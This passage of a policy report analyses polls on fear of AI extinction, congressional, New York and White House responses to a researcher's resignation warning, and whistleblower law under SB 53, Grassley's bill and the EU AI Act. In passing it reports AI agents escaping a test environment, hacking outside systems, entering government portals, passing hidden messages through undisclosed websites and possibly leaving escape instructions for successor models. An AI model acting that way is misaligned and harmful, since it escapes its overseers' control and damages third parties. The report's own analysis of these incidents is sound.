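Pollsters have got very different answers depending on how they ask. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months later, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The August question made AI compete with other dangers, while the October question asked about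 AI alone, so the gap almost certainly doesn't mean that fear of AI tripled in two months.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is about half the Yahoo News figure, perhaps because "destroy humanity" can also mean a collapse that leaves survivors.

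Two polls came soon after the thread. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, while 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

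| Poll | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% picked AI |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
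| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

The September polls produced the highest figures in the table, but they also used the questions that were easiest to answer with a yes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call it a moderate risk. A question about concern is even looser, because people may answer based on how terrible extinction would be rather than how likely they think it is. So these polls do not show that belief rose after the thread.

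Quinnipiac repeated one question. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was up 11 points from a year earlier. The large increase therefore came before Coxon's thread, though people may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life.

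Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of respondents thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The results depend on the choices offered, as 52% chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

Opinion has also moved differently on the left and the right. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that possibility in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. Conservatives' concern seems not to have changed over three years of increasingly frequent warnings, which doesn't fit well with a cascade that affects everyone, though one could still have spread mainly among liberals. President Trump's dismissal of the danger may influence his supporters more than what AI researchers post.

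### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two. About 2% of all voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction prioritized AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity evidently made very little difference to which issues people most wanted politicians to address.

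The headline's conclusion that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Voters who can name only two issues have little room for anything beyond prices, jobs or health care, and some may think extinction is far off or that politicians could not prevent it. Others may not have thought about the question before a pollster asked. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

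The poll ended before the summer's break-ins became public, so its 6% figure may well be out of date. Repeating the same question would test Coxon's influence much better than another poll about whether people are worried.

### How many people support a pause

Whether the public supports Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving models depends on the alternatives offered. The polls below show this pattern clearly, though the bans they describe differ slightly.

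The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the firm released the result on 9 September. Coxon had resigned only the day before, so most of the interviews probably took place before anyone had heard of him. Two of the other figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June.

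| Poll | Alternative to a pause or ban | Support for the pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | None; people could only support or oppose it | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% |
| Public First for Politico | Continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

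Most people seem to want AI companies to go more slowly under rules, and they choose a ban mainly when the only alternative is doing nothing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded in mid-September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In another poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of respondents said in October that AI was developing too fast. These results are closer to the pacing that Amodei and Altman endorsed than to Coxon's ban.

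Sponsors can also get the answers they hope for without misreporting anything. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements read to them. In the same survey, 56% chose concern when given a choice between excitement and concern about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on these risks, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree without being worried.

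### Whom people trust

None of these polls asked whether people believed Coxon or Hubinger. Politico came closest by asking about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents thought those leaders genuinely believed it, while 26% thought, as some critics do, that they were marketing their products.

People think AI leaders are sincere even though they generally distrust them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This would make sense if people find it easier to believe an executive who admits that a product is dangerous than one who promises that it is safe. Respondents who think the leaders are sincere may still think they are wrong about extinction.

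It is hard to guess how Coxon would have done on the same question. He had left the company and given up the chance to own its shares, which might have made him more credible than Altman. But few people had heard of him before September, and some would have doubted him because he was 27. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, but people can support that without believing everything whistleblowers say.

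### Whether detail persuades

The focus groups provide some evidence on what makes a warning convincing. Engagious ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to find an effective case for AI safety rules. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

In the July round, the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

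This supports the critics' view that concrete warnings work better than general ones, but it was not a controlled experiment, since Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. It also rewrote other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The summary gives no figures for how large the effect was.

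A better study would randomly give people different versions of one warning, with or without a specific incident, and attribute each version to either a chief executive or a departing researcher. If about half of readers believe the vague version, the study would need roughly 1,600 people per version, far more than a focus group can include, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference.

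So far, there is little sign that the public held Coxon's vagueness against him the way journalists did. His post spread very widely without supporting documents, though many who saw it may not have been convinced. Conservatives in the July focus groups came closest to the journalists' complaint, since they wanted more than the word of important people.

A public event explained in plain language, not the leaked records that Taylor Lorenz asked for, seems to have won over some people in the focus groups. Coxon mentioned the "Hugging Face attack" in his thread but did not explain it. If most of his readers knew as little about it as the focus groups did, his best example would have meant little to them.

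### Whether the warning made people anxious

Forlini and Lorenz predicted that vague warnings would spread anxiety. The best baseline for testing this is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which found in August 2026 that half of Americans were worried about AI and 30% said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. Both findings predate the thread, so repeating the survey could show whether worry or anger grew afterwards.

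Other headlines suggest that concern did rise in September. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September, and YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll taken on 18–21 September found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the same run of warnings.

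No one can tell how much of this Coxon caused. Hubinger, Altman and Amodei all made alarming statements within days of his thread, and Forlini thought anxiety about AI had reached record levels before he posted. People can also tell a pollster that a risk is very serious without being distressed by it. In the Yahoo News survey in which a majority expected AI to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, almost the same share as among the whole public.

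The critics' more important claim was that vagueness makes the anxiety worse. The focus groups give some reason to doubt this, since many participants were "horrified" by the detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in. But after hearing the full message, which also proposed specific measures such as a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, even conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation. They preferred the individual measures to "more regulation" in general. A frightening warning may therefore be more useful when it comes with a specific remedy, even if the extra detail doesn't calm people.

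## How lawmakers and governments responded

Some American lawmakers were already working on remedies when Coxon resigned, because the summer's break-ins had alarmed them a month earlier. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that he cited each company's earlier statements that it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control.

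House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions to answer by 24 August, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. In letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, 51 House Democrats also called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

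Nobody could have drawn up such precise questions from a warning like Coxon's. But even with good evidence, the Democrats did not get a hearing, because they were in the minority and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could get the chief executives to testify under oath.

### The first week after the thread

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's posts. Most were Democrats, but Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum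 on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described a five-step plan from Ro Khanna that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies.

Most of the responses Solender lists are proposed laws or calls for them, although he describes members as "frantically seeking answers". The main exception was Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a bipartisan select committee on AI, which could have gathered evidence before Congress chose a remedy. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to support one, and some members worried that it would clash with existing committees.

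The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee supported the select committee but rejected Coxon's warning. "I think he's wrong", the lawmaker told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Forlini and Lorenz had complained that Coxon gave too few details, but this lawmaker objected to how extreme his predictions were. An email showing that a lab had skipped a safety test would have done little to answer that objection. The lawmaker liked the idea of a select committee partly because it could "do that work for me".

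The Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were already working on a bill, and Gold's sources thought no other proposal had a chance of passing before 2027. Klobuchar said Congress clearly needed "to act now and not wait". Cruz said the bill dealt with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to those threats would not address Coxon's main fear, that people would lose control of AI.

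Two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own bill to have the government assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote that incidents of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. That argument does not depend on any forecast of extinction.

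House Republican leaders showed no urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrower bill on data centres. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

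President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Four days later he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because executives who had invented a danger for profit would be unlikely to ask for rules that could ruin them. He also wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. If so, an American pause might not work, but the danger could still be real.

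In Britain, the former Treasury minister who called for a treaty and the Labour MP who called for a ban also went straight to proposing remedies, but neither proposal committed the government to anything.

An Australian Senate inquiry asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear as it investigated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026).

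### The Senate briefing of 16 September

Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private, hour-long briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, names three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

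In his invitation, Sanders pointed to Coxon's post and said the experts would discuss "this recent incident" and the dangers of AI. The phrase could mean the resignation, but Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, takes it to mean the break-in, which would explain why Sanders invited Cotra.

The choice of speakers partly addressed the critics' complaint. Hinton and Tegmark could explain why they expected much worse to come, and Cotra could tell senators what OpenAI's models had done. Senators who doubted the forecasts could still ask about a documented event. But Coxon was not on the list, and Stan notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Senators could therefore learn a lot about one failure but probably much less about how the labs were making decisions that week.

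After speaking to senators at a private briefing, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously, as Cirrone reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026). He also said he wanted an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides whether new drugs can be sold in the United States. Tegmark has campaigned on these risks for years and spoke at the briefing himself, so he is not a neutral judge of how it went. The briefing has no public transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether any senator challenged the forecasts or asked for documents.

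A week later, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Coxon had instead suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### Coxon's testimony in New York

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, but does not appear to have testified to Congress by early December. The council was considering ten AI bills, and all 51 members took part. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

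OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing after the office of council speaker Julie Menin warned that it might subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court.

Coxon was more specific than he had been in his thread. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, though Stan's account gives no date. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This second claim is much closer to what Forlini had asked for, because it describes a current practice that an inspector could check by sampling recent code changes and finding out who had reviewed each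 one. However, he seems to have been speaking about the labs in general, so no single company had to answer him.

Turner gave the most checkable account because he identified a decision, a person and a document, all of which he had first described in a July essay. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but his account of the contract would be very weak evidence for that estimate even if Google confirmed every detail.

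Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", as Izaguirre reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Menin had a point, because the estimated risk affects which measures a legislator should choose. On the illustrative costs used earlier, any of Dwyer's three figures would easily justify an independent audit, but a temporary ban would be justified only if the risk were at least 20%. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. The council could reasonably have asked to see that case for any model OpenAI was training at the time.

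Menin also wanted more evidence from insiders. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that she invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". One of her bills would give whistleblowers a share of any resulting fines. She overstated their role when she said whistleblowers are "why the world learned" of AI's potential dangers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the summer's break-ins themselves. A city also has limited power over companies that operate worldwide.

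### The White House accord

Six days before the New York hearing, Trump had signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

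Trump had called the idea of extinction from AI a hoax, so he could hardly cite insiders' warnings about it as a reason for the accord. According to NPR, the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The accord also included protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That provision closely fits the summer's break-ins and has little to do with human extinction.

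Some experts objected to the accord's broad language, much as journalists had objected to Coxon's. Nobody can show that a company lacks "robust internal controls" until someone defines what counts as a failure. The promise to hire an auditor is easier to check. A White House body called the SI Force later gave it a deadline, telling frontier developers in early December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. An auditor could make a general promise specific, but the public will benefit only if the findings are shared beyond the company's board.

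The administration also acted more cautiously than Trump spoke. In the week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Trump said he did not want much cooperation because America was ahead. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was already, in effect, requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models.

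### The three federal bills in December

By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
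| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

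The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon wanted. It would let the regulator require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the bill would also cover unreleased models like those that worried lab employees in November. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

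The bills' provisions give some clues about which worries they address. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would apply naturally to a case like Hugging Face, in which a model harmed an outside company. The act's limits on growth make much more sense as a response to fears about recursive self-improvement. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could address either concern. These are only clues, because a sponsor can take a provision from an older bill or add one to win votes.

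Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, so it cannot have started as a response to Coxon. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A regulator could check whether a model met that definition from a company's records.

Scott Peters, another supporter, praised the original bill's uniform standards as an alternative to separate rules in fifty states, in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office. He credited the final text to advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups. The revised version and the other two bills would all leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised version by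 early December.

### What the warning caused

Many of the proposals predated 8 September, so not everything that followed can be credited to Coxon. Sanders had called for a pause in August, Lieu and Moran had their kill-switch bill, and Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were already drafting theirs. Solender's description of the warnings as having "breathed new life" into existing proposals seems about right.

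There is better evidence that Coxon influenced two events. Sanders used the thread to persuade senators to attend his briefing, although he had long campaigned on the issue and might well have held one anyway. Coxon also testified in New York at Menin's request, and she would have had no reason to invite him if he had left Anthropic quietly.

Coxon's influence on the bills is much harder to isolate, because any of several other events could have moved lawmakers who paid no attention to him. In the same week as the thread, Stan reports, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages. Later that month, news came out that AI agents had entered the systems of several federal agencies. Then Democrats won control of Congress from January, which gave them a good reason to write stronger bills.

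Another bill shows that insiders can influence legislation without leaking anything. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the open letter that lab employees signed in July. The bill would have federal researchers track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The letter's advantages over Coxon's thread were its very large number of signatories and a request that a legislator could easily turn into a bill.

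Hashim and colleagues write that within a few months, politicians' vague statements about doing something had turned into "concrete bill text". This is a partial reply at best to Lorenz, who feared that a vague warning would lead to terrible policy. The FRONTIER Act was already concrete in July, so general alarm can at most explain why the newer bills are stronger, and Congress has yet to vote on any of the three.

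## What makes a safety concern actionable for a regulator

Until Congress passes one of those bills, American officials who want to follow up an insider's warning have to rely on existing laws. A legislator can respond to general alarm by proposing a new rule, but a regulator needs an existing rule, the legal power to enforce it and facts that fall under it. An agency can't bring a case against a company for "gambling with our lives", but it might bring one for breaking a published safety commitment on a known date.

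How much an insider has to show depends on what the official is deciding:

- To protect the insider from retaliation, the law usually requires only a reasonable belief that something is wrong.
- To open an inquiry, an official needs a lead that is specific enough to follow.
- To penalise the company, the official has to prove that it broke a rule.

An employee can therefore deserve protection for a report that turns out to be mistaken, and a good report can start an inquiry that ends without a penalty. Lorenz's demand for "actual proof" is close to the standard for imposing a penalty, and whistleblower laws generally expect far less of a single employee.

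### Whom California's SB 53 protects

The most relevant American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must comply with it, which can make a company's own safety promises legally binding.

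SB 53 forbids the AI companies it covers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve a breach of any law. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" the report. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists or the public.

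A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
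- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law therefore explicitly recognises Coxon's main fear, loss of control, as a danger, but he very probably was not a covered employee. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a term that includes fatal losses of control and some cases of models deceiving their developers. Pretraining researchers like Coxon make models more capable and do not normally have any of those responsibilities. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic and work on alignment and oversight, probably do fit the definition. They thus had better legal protection for reporting a danger than Coxon, who resigned, although it would not have extended to their posts on X.

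Coxon had some legal protection if he worked in California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, points to an older section of the state's labour code. It protects every employee based in California who reports a suspected violation of any state or federal law to a government agency. Coxon could have reported a breach of SB 53 under that section while still employed. But it would not have covered most of what he described, because those dangers broke no law.

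SB 53 also makes retaliation easier for covered employees to prove. They need to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This partly solves the problem that Sayidali and colleagues saw in OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January. It might not have helped her, though, because her reported concerns about an adult mode and child safety do not obviously meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

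### The dispute over the law's late amendments

According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts of the law protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, until amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles. The final law also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for outside audits. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, some advocates might not have had a chance to update their positions, because the latest changes had gone into print only late the week before.

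Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower wording, arguing that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Encode does not represent the industry, and it later accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. But Gandhi's worry about secrets applies mainly to public disclosure, and SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company. A pretraining researcher's confidential report to the Attorney General seems no more likely to endanger a trade secret than a safety researcher's.

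A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that has yet to happen, or a breach of the law, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The Public Press therefore went too far when it concluded that the law does not protect people who speak before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers and which events companies must report, not what a covered employee may report.

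*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes a better case against the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An employee who expects a model to seriously injure 40 people would not meet the casualty threshold, and few employees could predict a casualty count anyway. Luskin also notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and insiders should be able to know this before they contact one.

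### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

Federal law protects government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The standard sets no minimum number of casualties, and decades of court decisions have partly clarified what it means. The law does not cover the staff of private AI companies, but the main federal proposal to protect them borrows its wording.

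A well-known test was the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, whom the Interior Department removed after she spoke to a newspaper. According to The Washington Post, she had said too few officers were available to stop drunk drivers on a named parkway. In 2010 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, reversed the charge based on her public remarks about security and accidents, but upheld another for discussing budget deliberations with the same reporter. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, then ordered the department to cancel her removal, more than six years after she lost her job.

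In the Chambers litigation, the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could occur only under speculative conditions or in the distant future is a weaker basis for protection. Coxon's forecast is very strong on seriousness and moderately strong on timing, since he spoke of the next couple of years. Hubinger and Lambert disagree about how likely the harm is.

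His forecast falls furthest short of the requirement to be "specific". Chambers named a road, a shortage of officers and the offence they could not prevent. An equivalent warning about AI would identify a model, a missing safeguard and the harm that could follow, for instance that a particular hacking agent runs for days with nobody watching it. The Environmental Law Institute adds that a policy disagreement on its own is not protected. An official could easily classify Coxon's fifth post as a policy disagreement, since it is about whether private companies should enter the race at all.

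The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would extend a version of this standard to AI companies. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in any role who report a violation of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a superior. Someone who lost a job for doing so could get it back, with double back pay.

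The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. William Saunders testified in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models, which is almost exactly the kind of report this provision covers. Coxon's thread is a poor fit, partly because he addressed the public. Chambers kept her protection despite talking to a newspaper, but Grassley's bill would not protect an AI researcher who did the same.

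Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They fear that an employee would have to show both a danger and a poor response to it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill reduces this problem by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" that such a failure has occurred. But employees often don't know how their company has responded to a danger, so the words could still deter them from reporting it.

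Gitau and colleagues also show that seemingly minor definitions can determine whether an employee is protected. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law to protect people who report fraud at public companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Grassley's bill has a similar gap, since it does not clearly protect staff of outside evaluators such as METR from retaliation by the lab whose models they test. It also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 would get no federal protection.

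In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Grassley's own bill is still pending and will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends.

### Securities law, New York and the European Union

Insiders can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the whistleblower rules of the SEC (2021), a person qualifies as a whistleblower by providing written information about a possible violation of securities law "that has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur". To earn a reward, the person generally has to provide information that is "specific, credible, and timely" enough to make staff open or widen an inquiry, and the inquiry has to end in a large enough penalty. The phrase is a good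 description of a useful lead in any field, because staff know where to look, have some reason to believe the information, and can still act on it.

This route became more important for Anthropic staff in November, when the company sold shares to the public. But securities law is meant to protect investors from deception rather than to protect people from AI. An employee who told the SEC that AI could cause human extinction would be telling it nothing new, because Anthropic's prospectus already mentions the possibility. An employee who showed that the company had skipped a safety test it told investors it had run would be much more likely to be useful.

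New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also protects more whistleblowers than California does, because an existing state law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A pretraining researcher employed in New York could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, while a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco would not.

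OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice on complying with the EU's AI Act. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks if that person has "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". Kodama and Chen note that staff whose contracts come under EU law were to gain enforceable protection from August 2026, and that the EU's AI Office has an online tool for their reports. The code also mentions people "publishing" such information, but it is unclear whether that would cover a thread on X.

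The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. An insider cannot issue one but could give the panel the facts. This process suits a well-argued technical warning better than most whistleblower laws do, because nobody has to accuse the company of breaking a rule. However, the alert must concern a particular model, and Coxon's thread did not identify one.

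| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
| California's general labour law | All employees in the state | A suspected violation of any law | In force |
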